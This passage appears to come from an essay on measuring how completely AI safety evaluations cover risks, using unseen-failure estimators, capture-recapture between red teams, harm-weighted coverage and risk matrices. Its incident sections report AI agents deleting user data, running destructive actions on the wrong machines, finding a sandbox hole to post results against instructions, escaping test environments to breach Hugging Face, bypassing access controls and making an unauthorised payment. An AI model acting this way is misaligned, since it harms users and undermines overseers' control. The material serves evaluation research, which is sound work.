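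Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative. The imbalance also arises partly because anyone who writes fixed items and a fixed scoring rule has to decide in advance what a failure looks like, and 186 of the 210 benchmarks use fixed data. Expert red-teamers and people who monitor real use have a better chance of finding something unexpected, but the survey wasn't designed to count their work. The figure of 2 in 210 is therefore weak evidence that nobody is looking for surprises, but much better evidence that a suite made up only of benchmarks will rarely find any.

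The five benchmarks on neglected problems may point to the gap that is easiest to close. Researchers in other parts of machine learning already know, for example, that models do worse on data unlike their training data, so a developer only has to ask them. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state what they leave out. For the rest, a reader can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

### How often is the next failure a new one?

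Nobody can count the risks that nobody has thought of, but the failures already found give some indication of whether many more types remain. Testers using the same methods will probably find many more types if most of those found so far have turned up only once, and few more if the same few types keep turning up.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing turned this idea into a formula, which Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. If testers have recorded n failures, and f₁ types of failure have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next failure is of a new type is about

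U = f₁ / n

With 200 failures and 30 types seen only once, U is 30/200, or 15%. This is because each of the 30 one-off failures would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199, while the remaining 170 would not.

This doesn't mean that 15% of the types are missing. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao uses f₂, the number of types seen exactly twice, and estimates that at least f₁²/(2f₂) types are unseen. If f₂ is 15, that is at least about 30 types. There could be far more if most of them are very rare, and a rare type of failure can still be severe.

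Böhme's *STADS* (2018) brought these methods to fuzzing, in which a program tests software with many automatically generated inputs. Böhme compares fuzzing to an ecologist's sampling of species, where a species might be a particular path through the code. The formula is useful even if the fuzzer hasn't found any errors, because an error would count as a new species. The chance that the next input exposes an error therefore can't be higher than the chance that it finds a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this upper bound and a way to project it forward, which helps engineers judge how much risk would remain after more testing.

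The method suits a fuzzer better than a red team, because a simple fuzzer draws its inputs in much the same way throughout. A person who finds a new jailbreak may try twenty variations of it, which makes one-offs look rarer, or move straight on to something else, which makes them look more common. The 15% also applies only to failures found by the same kind of testing. Members of the public will do things the testers never tried, and the next failure they encounter may be much more likely to be new.

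U also depends on how finely testers divide failures into types. It is 100% if they give every failure its own type and zero if they call every failure a jailbreak. Testers should settle on the types before they calculate U, just as a developer should settle on its cells before it calculates coverage.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) postulates that, within one area of application, the number of known types of language model failure grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. If growth follows that curve, each doubling of the failures adds the same number of types. Starting from 200 failures and a 15% chance that the next failure is of a new type, the next 200 failures would add about 21 types, and the 400 after that would add another 21. Testers would keep finding new types, but less and less often. The paper acknowledges that the measurement needed to test this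 is missing. A developer with a dated record of its red-team failures could make that measurement by counting how many types it had seen after 50, 100 and 200 failures.

### What the overlap between two teams reveals

Evaluators can use two red teams to estimate how many risks they have not yet found, with a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and fish again later. If 40% of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish.

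Suppose that team A finds 40 types of failure, team B finds 30, and 12 types are on both lists. Team A found 12 of team B's 30 types, or 40%. If team B's finds are a fair sample of everything there is to find, team A found about 40% of all types, so the total is

N = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 types, which leaves about 42 that neither team found. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 shared types. A standard 95% interval for the total number of types runs from about 65 to 130.

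A more serious problem is that red-teamers often read the same papers and try the same tricks. Suppose there are 100 types, 50 of them easy for people with these habits to find and 50 hard. Team A finds 36 easy types and 4 hard ones, and team B finds 27 easy types and 3 hard ones. Even if the teams never speak, they will have about 20 types in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives (40 × 30) / 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 types and would conclude that about 10 remain, when the true number is 50.

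Some failures may be out of reach for both teams, for example because neither runs the model for more than an hour. The estimate can't include these failures because they don't affect the overlap. If the teams divide the work, the estimate will be too high. For example, if one team concentrates on cyberattacks and the other on self-harm, they might find only three types of failure in common, and the formula would give 400. A developer that wants a useful estimate should hire teams with different backgrounds and ask them to search the same areas.

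Software engineers have used capture-recapture for years to estimate how many faults reviewers missed. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites a review of ten years of this research, along with a newer use in security audits that language models perform on web applications. The paper applies the method to AI agents, with several incomplete logs in place of reviewers, and sets out six conditions for using it. All its data are synthetic, so it can't show how many actions real logs miss.

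Red-teaming language models seems a natural next use for this method. A developer that hires two outside groups to look for the same kinds of failure already has both lists, and would mainly need to agree with them on what counts as the same type of failure. Publishing the result would reveal little to an attacker, because the developer would need to disclose only three numbers.

### Searching without a fixed set of questions

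These estimates only give a developer an idea of how much is missing. To find out what is missing, testers need an open-ended search, in which they choose each new attempt based on what has happened so far.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automated version. The researchers argue that fixed suites are useful for comparing models, but that a red-team system should also discover new failures. Their program writes and refines prompts within a fixed budget of queries, and they measure how far each successful prompt is from known attacks. They also report how many of six threat categories the program triggered, so it may find new attacks, but only for threats already on the list. Most automated red-teaming probably has this limit, and Yu and colleagues would call such testing a search for known unknowns.

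The same researchers measure how many distinct vulnerabilities the program finds per unit of time. This is a good measure of speed, but a program can be fast because there are many vulnerabilities to find. To estimate how many remain, the researchers would also need to count the vulnerabilities the program found only once.

OpenAI's experience with prompt injection shows that an automated search for attacks can find weaknesses that a fixed test misses. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model in the summer of 2026, scored a perfect 1.000 on the fixed test "Connectors". OpenAI also has an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which learned to find weaknesses through self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks hidden in material the model reads succeeded 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's updated tests. The Connectors test had been too easy.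 The model scored 0.910 on a fixed test with stronger attacks, so better fixed tests can find some of the weaknesses that a search would.

Automated auditing tools allow a broader search. Anthropic's Petri, released as open source in October 2025, starts from a short plain-language instruction. An AI auditor invents a scenario and simulates the user and the tools over many turns, and a judge model then scores the conversation. Researchers can test a new suspicion quickly, without first building a benchmark. But people still write the instructions and decide what the judge looks for, so an audit can miss a harm that none of them thought of.

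OpenAI also searches records of real use. For its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, replaced the last answer with one from Sol, and had a program label the results. OpenAI looked through the results for entirely new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. In these conversations, Sol almost never reasoned about how it would be graded, which suggests that it seldom took them for tests.

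This reassurance is limited because replacing a single answer can't reveal behaviour that takes hours to develop, and conversations with an old model don't include the tasks that people would trust only to a new one. OpenAI used a similar method for its staff's coding sessions, with another model imitating the tools. When Sol had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

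An open-ended search is a poor way to compare models because it adapts to each one, so no two models get the same test. The problems it finds become more useful once testers turn them into fixed test items and run them on every later model. If a problem doesn't fit any existing cell, the developer should also add a new cell, even though this will lower its coverage figure until it has built a test for it.

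### Did the tests foresee what went wrong?

Evaluators can also check a suite against real incidents. When a model causes harm, they can ask whether the developer had no relevant test, had one that missed the problem, or had received a warning. OpenAI's record is especially useful for this because the company publishes long system cards and has begun to disclose its failures. By mid-October 2026 it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

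The best-documented warning came in July 2026, when several developers complained that GPT-5.6 Sol had erased their data. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a damaged live database and an investor who lost almost all the files on his Mac. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI engineer explaining that this happened most often when users gave the model full access without the usual protections. While trying to set up a temporary folder, the model would delete the user's home folder by mistake.

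OpenAI had a fixed test of whether models avoid overwriting users' data. Sol scored 0.83, down from 0.88 for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI wrote that it "remains strong". If the score is a simple success rate, the failure rate rose from 12% to 17%.

The simulated coding sessions gave a much clearer warning. In them, Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw the same behaviour when its staff used the model. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it picked three others and ran a destructive clean-up on them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, published on 26 June 2026, about two weeks before the complaints, mentioned the tendency to go beyond users' intentions.

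OpenAI therefore knew about the problem, judged that the absolute rates were low, advised users to supervise the model and released it. Better coverage would not have changed much. The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, because the same card reported other changes for the worse, such as a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07%. For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings and found them significantly less likely.

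OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that limited internal use of a research model, built to work alone for very long periods, revealed novel failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. In an example that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the public rules for the task asked for a post on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

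Those earlier models had what WASP calls "security by incompetence", and a test that recorded only successful escapes would have passed them. Mowshowitz argues that a model's failure to find a hole isn't reassuring if the model was looking for one, which seems right. If OpenAI had counted attempts as well as escapes, it might have noticed the problem one model generation earlier.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new evaluations from the failures and then restored limited access. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI says little about how it will catch behaviour it hasn't anticipated. OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of evaluations can cover everything, and also relies on close monitoring and the ability to pause a model.

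The most serious case of the summer was the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During cybersecurity evaluations in July, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environments, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The model mainly responsible was never meant for release, so it is slightly unfair to ask whether the pre-release suite missed this. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its programs for monitoring models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. It built an evaluation for this behaviour only afterwards. An internal team had seen an agent use the message board in late May, but the people who led the response to an outage in early July didn't know about the board or its significance.

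OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 hacking tasks in the evaluation, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. A suite that contains only solvable tasks would leave out a condition that seems to have driven the agents to extreme behaviour. OpenAI also found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold under the software and instructions that ChatGPT's customers get. For a rare behaviour, testers who used only those settings would have needed about 100 times as many trials to have the same chance of seeing it.

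Each of these incidents fits a risk that was already on at least one list. Li and colleagues' ten risks for AI agents include collusion and loss of control, and nine of their 40 benchmarks focus on interacting agents. OpenAI lacked a more specific test of whether agents that are supposed to work separately would find their own way to communicate. A developer could have run all nine benchmarks and still not have tested that. Many of the surprises in the next few years may likewise involve risks already marked as covered. However, people tend to fit incidents into categories they know, and OpenAI's disclosures cover only misaligned behaviour, so a new kind of harm might not appear there.

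### Where the record is too thin

In one of the 19 cases, an internal model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Forlini reports that the automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, so it didn't consistently treat the behaviour as a problem. Outsiders can't match the case to a system card because they don't know which model was involved.

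In another case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't provided and made a payment from it. This happened on 26 June, the day OpenAI published the preview card, and OpenAI discovered it in September. Sol had scored 0.98 on a test of whether it asks for confirmation before financial transactions. The payment may have been the kind of failure that kept the score below 1, or the test may not have included anything like it. The system card also describes Sol copying stored login credentials without permission, which looks like a warning about the same behaviour. The public account isn't detailed enough to show which of these readings is right.

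Outside investigators have had limited time to add to the record. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. When a news report exposed another incident, which involved a wiki, OpenAI replied that it had considered the case similar to ones it had already shared, and that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far wouldn't cover such events.

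Even a complete record of incidents would make suites look worse than they are, because it would omit problems that tests found and developers fixed before release. OpenAI, for example, made such a fix after SecureBio reported missing refusals on biosecurity screening. A fair check would include these successes, along with the warnings that were not followed by harm.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. Using capture-recapture to compare the cases that involve OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own list of 19 would probably underestimate how many incidents nobody has documented. Both lists probably depend on what OpenAI notices and chooses to disclose, so they would share more cases than two independent lists would, which lowers the estimate.

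## Can a coverage score mislead when some risks are far worse than others?

Plain coverage counts every cell once. When a developer adds a newly discovered risk to its list, coverage falls by the same amount whether the risk is clumsy flattery or a pandemic. A suite can therefore score well by testing many small risks and leaving out the few that could do enormous damage.

An evaluator can correct for this by giving each cell an expected harm, which is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. In the table below, likelihood means the chance that the model has the problem and that the problem causes harm if nobody catches it. Severity is in arbitrary units, and all the figures, like the suite, are invented.

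| Cell | Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 2 | 1 | E1, E2 |
| Self-harm advice | 20% | 20 | 4 | E1, E2 |
| Privacy leaks | 40% | 5 | 2 | E3 |
| Cyberattack help | 5% | 200 | 10 | E1 |
| Bioweapon help | 0.05% | 100,000 | 50 | E4 |
| Undermining oversight | 0.2% | 25,000 | 50 | E5 |

E5 is a new and fairly rough test of whether the model undermines oversight. E1, E2 and E3 together cover four of the six cells, or 67%, but those cells account for only 17 of the 117 units of expected harm, or 15%. E4 and E5 cover 33% of the cells and 85% of the harm. Someone who saw only the share of cells covered would prefer the first suite, even though it has no test for the two worst risks.

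The 15% and 85% are weighted coverage:

weighted coverage = expected harm in tested cells / expected harm in all cells

For the developer's original suite, E1 to E4, it is 67/117, or 57%, compared with a plain coverage of 83%.

A developer can raise plain coverage by splitting a covered risk into more cells, but this doesn't raise weighted coverage. If the developer splits hate speech into five cells, they still share a single unit of expected harm, so weighted coverage stays at 57%. Merging cells, however, can hide a gap in weighted coverage. If the developer combines cyberattack help and undermining oversight into "security risks", E1 counts as covering all 60 units and weighted coverage reaches 100%.

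*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) uses the same formula for much narrower cells. Its example is a chatbot that answers the public's questions during a measles outbreak. Experts break a requirement such as "do not increase transmission risk" into criteria they can check against a single answer, and weight each criterion by the consequences of failure. Failing to ask whether a patient is vaccinated could lead to advice that endangers other people, so it gets a heavier weight than answering a question about some other disease.

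The method counts a criterion as covered once it has a result of pass, fail or "cannot be determined". An inconclusive result on the most heavily weighted criterion therefore raises coverage as much as a pass or fail would. The experts record whether the evidence was sufficient, but their judgement doesn't change the coverage figure.

### Harm that the tests would miss

Weighted coverage gives full credit for a tick. E4 gets all 50 units for bioweapon help, although it would find a problem there only 10% of the time. A better measure multiplies each cell's expected harm by the chance that the suite misses the problem:

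undetected harm = Σ h × (1 − D)

where h is a cell's expected harm and D is the suite's detection probability for that cell. The next table uses the detection probabilities from earlier, with the better test where two share a cell, and assumes 0.3 for E5.

| Cell | Expected harm | Undetected by E1 to E3 | Undetected by E4 and E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Self-harm advice | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |
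| Privacy leaks | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Cyberattack help | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Bioweapon help | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Undermining oversight | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| Total | 117 | 108.7 | 97 |

E4 and E5 still come out ahead, but while they cover 85% of the expected harm, they would detect only 17% of it. Running all five evaluations would put a tick in every column but leave 88.7 units of expected harm undetected, about 76% of the total.

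The better suite depends on the weights. Suppose the two worst cells each have an expected harm of w and the other four keep theirs. E1 to E3 detect 8.3 units of expected harm, while E4 and E5 detect 0.1w + 0.3w, so E4 and E5 detect more when w is above about 21. Weighted coverage favors E4 and E5 when w is above only 8.5, because it doesn't account for how weak they are. When w is between 8.5 and about 21, weighted coverage therefore favors E4 and E5 even though E1 to E3 detect more expected harm.

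Which suite is better also depends on how often E5 detects oversight problems. With w at 50, E1 to E3 would become the better suite if E5 detected less than about 7% of them.

The formula assumes that every detected problem gets solved, which is optimistic. For example, OpenAI knew before release that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes deleted data without permission, and released it anyway. The formula also assumes one detection probability for a whole cell, although a test may find the mild problems and miss the severe ones.

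### Few evaluations record severity

To estimate expected harm, evaluators need to know how bad a failure is, but most safety tests don't record this. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 safety benchmarks they studied report mainly the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels, for example by citing earlier research, an industry standard or a policy on acceptable use. The other 22 rely on their designers' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason.

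Benchmarks for AI agents also rarely weight failures by severity. Among the 40 that Li and colleagues surveyed, only ToolEmu and ODCV-Bench do. In most of the others, an agent that sends an unnecessary notification could count the same as one that transfers $10,000 to the wrong account. ODCV-Bench's judges grade how badly an agent broke its constraints, but its headline figure, the misalignment rate, counts every run graded 3 or higher the same.

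*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) shows what a pass-or-fail score can hide. The study graded attacks on AI agents by severity, starting at level 0, where the agent did nothing of consequence. With a filter on the agent's tools, the attack success rate fell to zero, but in one episode (2% of the total) the agent still reached level 4 by switching to another channel. Without the filter, GPT-4o mini reached level 3 or higher in 70% of episodes. Its attack success rate was only 48%, so at least 22% of episodes involved a fairly serious action that the rate didn't count.

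One episode is enough to show that the scoring rule can give a success rate of zero even when a serious outcome occurs. But one episode from a single suite is weak evidence about filters in general.

### Weighting failures by how often they occur

Yu and colleagues propose a first step towards expected harm that needs no severity grades. They multiply a model's failure rate on a type of request by the share of real queries that are of that type:

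calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of more than a million real queries to chatbots.

Two of the four results in the main table are wrong. For violence and extremism, the table lists a refusal rate of 0.806 and a prevalence of 0.0079, so the result should be the non-refusal rate times the prevalence, 0.194 × 0.0079, or about 0.0015. The table gives 0.0115. For sexual content, the result should be 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 0.009, but the table gives 0.0012. Swapping the two prevalences produces both of the table's results.

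The paper's appendix shows where the mistake lies. There, the model refuses 80.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those about violence and extremism, the reverse of the main table. So the prevalences are correct, and the refusal rates and results are in each other's rows. The corrected figures are:

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Failures per million queries, main table | Failures per million queries, corrected |
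|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 10 | 10 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 70 | 70 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,200 | 11,500 |

The error affects one of Yu and colleagues' comparisons. Hate and toxicity appear to differ from violence and extremism by a factor of more than 160, but the real factor is about 17. Their general point still holds, because refusal rates between 80% and 98% conceal differences of up to a thousandfold in how often users would encounter a failure.

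However, frequency alone is a dangerous basis for setting priorities. Suppose one query in a million seeks serious help with a bioweapon, and the model fails on 60% of those queries. That is 0.6 failures per million queries, which would put bioweapons at the bottom of the table, far below self-harm. Bioweapons would matter as much as sexual content only if a bioweapon failure were about 19,000 times as harmful on average. This is plausible if even a tiny share of such answers contributed to an attack, but data on how often people ask cannot establish it.

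Past queries are also a poor guide to attackers, who may be rare, persistent and absent from any public collection of conversations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and that frequency isn't enough, and in the appendix they also multiply by severity.

They illustrate this with the cost of copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo on a medium-sized platform with 3.65 million queries a year. About 1% of queries look like jailbreaks, the model fails on 0.6% of the relevant ones, and roughly 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit or payment. A typical American award is $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives about $14,000 a year, which they report as on the order of $10,000.

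The typical award is the average on a logarithmic scale, which is much lower than the ordinary average because a few awards are huge. An award two standard deviations above the typical one on that scale is $2.9 million. If awards follow the lognormal curve these figures imply, the ordinary average is about 13 times the typical award, or roughly $400,000. The expected cost is then closer to $180,000 a year, and the largest 16% of awards account for about 90% of the money.

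Yu and colleagues chose the typical award to show a baseline rather than a worst case. But expected harm is an average, so an estimate based on a typical case will miss most of the harm in a cell where rare cases are far worse than the rest. With bioweapon help, for example, the typical failure probably leads to no harm.

Weighting by frequency can also make a score reflect a model's popularity rather than how well it answers. Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from poor answers to American teenagers in conversations about suicide attempts. Their figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that for Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of cases. This was largely because they assumed a platform share of 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% for Claude Sonnet 5. The estimate would be useful to a health official deciding where to intervene, but it would mislead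 a parent choosing between the two chatbots.

### Grades that look like numbers

Critics of weighted scores often start with the severity grades. Many are ordinal, meaning they rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. A grade of 4 is worse than a grade of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so adding or multiplying the grades can produce meaningless results.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the tables that many organisations use to combine a grade for frequency with a grade for severity. He showed that a typical table can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Decisions based on the table can be worse than random ones if frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms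 tend to be rare, as they do in a list that runs from hate speech to bioweapons.

In the invented suite, for example, suppose the developer grades likelihood and severity from 1 to 5. Each step covers a tenfold range, and any severity above 10,000 units gets the top grade.

| Cell | Likelihood grade | Severity grade | Product | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
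| Self-harm advice | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Privacy leaks | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Cyberattack help | 4 | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Bioweapon help | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Undermining oversight | 3 | 5 | 15 | 50 |

Bioweapon help now ties with self-harm advice and ranks below cyberattack help, although its expected harm is five times that of cyberattack help. If the developer uses the products as weights, E1 to E3 cover 56% of the total and E4 and E5 cover 44%, so ranking by the grades puts the wrong suite first.

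AI researchers already use scores of this kind. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) converts low, medium and high severity into 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so, other things being equal, three low-severity disclosures count as much as one high-severity disclosure. For their test with teenagers, Yu and colleagues asked experts how far apart the levels were and got 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so ten cases at the lowest harmful level count as much as one at the highest. Those values are still judgements, but Yu and colleagues were right to ask about the distance between levels.

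A five-point scale can compress the differences in severity between risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over five years. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The average severity was 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks and 3.44 for false information. If a developer used these averages as weights, the weights for the two risks would differ by less than 2%.

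The same experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.8% for false information, assuming nobody took extra precautions. The averages hide this difference because the levels cover such unequal amounts of harm. For physical harm, level 3 means between one and 99 deaths, level 4 means up to a million, and level 5 means more than a million. Averaging the level numbers treats all steps between levels as equal, including the step from 99 deaths to a million.

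This objection rules out arithmetic on grades, but it doesn't apply to expected harms in real units such as deaths or dollars. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with risk matrices and concludes that people should replace them with full quantification. The remaining difficulty is finding the numbers that full quantification requires.

### Guesses, extremes and interests

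There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the 95% interval for a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. That interval describes uncertainty about the average opinion of such experts, so its apparent precision doesn't extend to the risk itself. Forecasting tournaments produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but they used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, a developer could choose between respectable sources whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

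Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts aren't trained forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that the experts disagreed most about the most extreme outcomes. They describe the results as a summary of beliefs, not real-world frequencies.

Dobbe argues that probabilistic risk assessment may be unsuitable for AI because failures arise from complicated interactions between people and systems, not from parts that break at random. Yu and colleagues cite this argument and reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use probabilities to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety margins. Their reply seems right as a defence of rough estimates, but it doesn't justify reporting the share of expected harm a suite covers as precisely as 57%.

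Even without guessed weights, a coverage score depends on an assumption about relative importance, because it counts hate speech and bioweapon help equally. That assumption is much less believable than most of the guesses.

A harder problem is that one extreme weight can dominate both measures. Suppose someone persuades the developer that undermining oversight could end in human extinction and deserves a weight of 10,000. E5 alone would then have a weighted coverage of more than 99%. The undetected-harm measure would not fix this, because raising E5's detection probability by one percentage point would reduce undetected harm by 100 units, more than perfect tests for the other five cells combined.

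A danger that really is 200 times worse than a bioweapon should dominate the decision. But the largest weight is usually also the least certain, so the whole result depends on the number that people know least about. A large weight on one danger is also a poor reason to drop a simple test for self-harm advice, which takes few resources and prevents harm that certainly occurs.

Finally, whoever sets the weights can steer the result. A developer that has only E1 to E3 could argue that both severe risks are ten times less likely than the table assumes, and nobody could disprove it. The expected harms of those risks would fall from 50 to 5, and the suite's weighted coverage would rise from 15% to 63%.

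The bias can come from the wording of a question as well as from self-interest. Saeri and colleagues also asked all their experts which three risks worried them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth of 24 on that question but 20th by average severity. Some of the gap may reflect who answered, since experts rated severity only in areas they knew but could name any three risks as their top worries.

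A developer can make the score harder to manipulate by fixing and recording the weights before testing, as *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* requires. If the developer also publishes the weights, an outsider can recalculate the score with different ones. Weights from people who don't work for the developer would be better still. In the survey, only nine of the experts who gave their type of employer worked for a leading AI company.

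People can also disagree about what should go into a weight. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), a protocol for testing self-driving cars, multiplies severity by exposure, the difficulty of detecting the hazard, and the risk that good average performance will make people trust the system too much. The last factor would suit AI models well, because users may stop checking a model's answers after a long record of polite and accurate ones. But someone has to estimate each extra factor.

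### Alternatives to a single score

Evaluators who distrust a single set of weights can use a range. If the expected harm of each severe cell could be anything from 5 to 500, E1 to E3 would detect between 1% and 31% of the total harm, and E4 and E5 would detect between 7% and 29%. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from them which suite is better. The threshold calculated earlier is more helpful. E4 and E5 are better whenever each severe cell has an expected harm above about 21. People who can't agree on an exact weight may well agree that it is above 21, or at least see that this is what they disagree about.

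A range is less useful if its ends are chosen badly. The developer could end the range at 20 and report that E1 to E3 win under every assumption it considered.

Another remedy is to set a minimum standard for each severe cell. For example, a regulator could require a detection probability of at least 0.5 wherever a failure could do more than 10,000 units of harm, however unlikely the failure is. Neither suite would pass, and neither would all five evaluations together. E1 to E3 don't test the two severe cells, and E4 and E5 reach only 0.1 and 0.3.

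The car industry has long used a rule of this kind. Manufacturers graded each possible fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how likely their checks were to miss it, then multiplied the three grades. Quality Digest compares a fault graded 10, 8 and 3 with one graded 3, 8 and 10. Both score 240, but the first can kill the customer and the second is a minor annoyance. The method therefore required attention to any fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total score. A newer manual from American and German industry bodies replaces the multiplied score with a table that gives severity the most weight. SAE International, an engineering standards body, added this "action priority" approach to its own standard in 2021.

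Developers already have thresholds for dangerous capabilities in a model. A minimum standard would apply to the tests instead, and would require that they be able to find the problem. Its main attraction is that it needs no estimate of how likely the problem is. However, it needs a line between severe and ordinary cells, and a cell just below that line gets no protection. It also needs the probability that a test would detect the problem, which nobody knows for most real tests. A regulator might therefore have to specify methods, such as using expert attackers, testing a version of the model without safeguards and running a trial on models with planted flaws.

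If no existing test can meet the standard, which could easily happen for the risk of a model undermining oversight, the developer has to hold back the model or argue for an exception. A regulator that isn't prepared for either outcome will be under pressure to lower the standard until current tests meet it.

A simpler step is to name the worst untested cell next to any coverage figure. For E1 to E3, bioweapon help and undermining oversight tie for worst, and for E4 and E5, the worst is cyberattack help. Ordinal severity grades are enough for this, and "nobody tested whether the model undermines oversight" is harder to ignore than 83%. But E4's blunt questions would count as a test of bioweapon help, so it would no longer be named. Evaluators can avoid this by naming the cell with the most undetected harm, tested or not. With all five evaluations, that is still bioweapon help, at 45 units.

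The last option is to publish the matrix without a total. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a "set of triplets", each made up of what could happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. By that definition, a single figure for expected harm leaves out part of the risk, because a 50% chance of losing two units and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million have the same expected loss.

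Engineers often display the whole set as a curve. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* traces one version, the FN curve, to the nuclear industry of the 1960s. It shows how likely accidents are to exceed each number of deaths, so regulators can set separate limits for large and small accidents. For the invented suites, two points on such a curve are enough to show what the totals hide. The table gives the expected number of harms each suite would miss if it tested 100,000 similar models.

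| Size of harm | E1 to E3 | E4 and E5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units or more | 3,750 | 5,185 |
| 10,000 units or more | 250 | 185 |

E1 to E3 miss fewer serious harms, and E4 and E5 miss fewer catastrophic ones. A developer might reasonably care more about catastrophic harms, but the table lets readers see that choice and object to it. It also shows that neither suite prevents many of the 250 catastrophes that would occur without tests.

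Without a total, whoever decides whether to release the model will weigh the risks privately if nobody has done so in writing. A reader faced with dozens of columns may simply count the ticks, which again gives every risk equal weight. Of these options, the minimum standard is probably the best protection against a catastrophic gap, because good results elsewhere can't offset a failure. A weighted total is more useful for comparing two suites that both meet the standard, provided the developer publishes the matrix, the weights and the point at which the answer would change.

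## How should evaluations be chosen when time and money are limited?

A developer rarely gets to choose between two finished suites. More often it has a long list of possible tests, a release date, and a budget that will pay for only some of them. If each cell has an expected harm h, the task is to find the set of tests S that stays within the budget and has the highest

F(S) = sum of h over all cells that at least one test in S covers

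The set with the highest F also has the highest weighted coverage.

A developer with five candidate tests and money for two can check all ten possible pairs. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of tests grows. There are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 of the 195 benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue.

### Adding one test at a time

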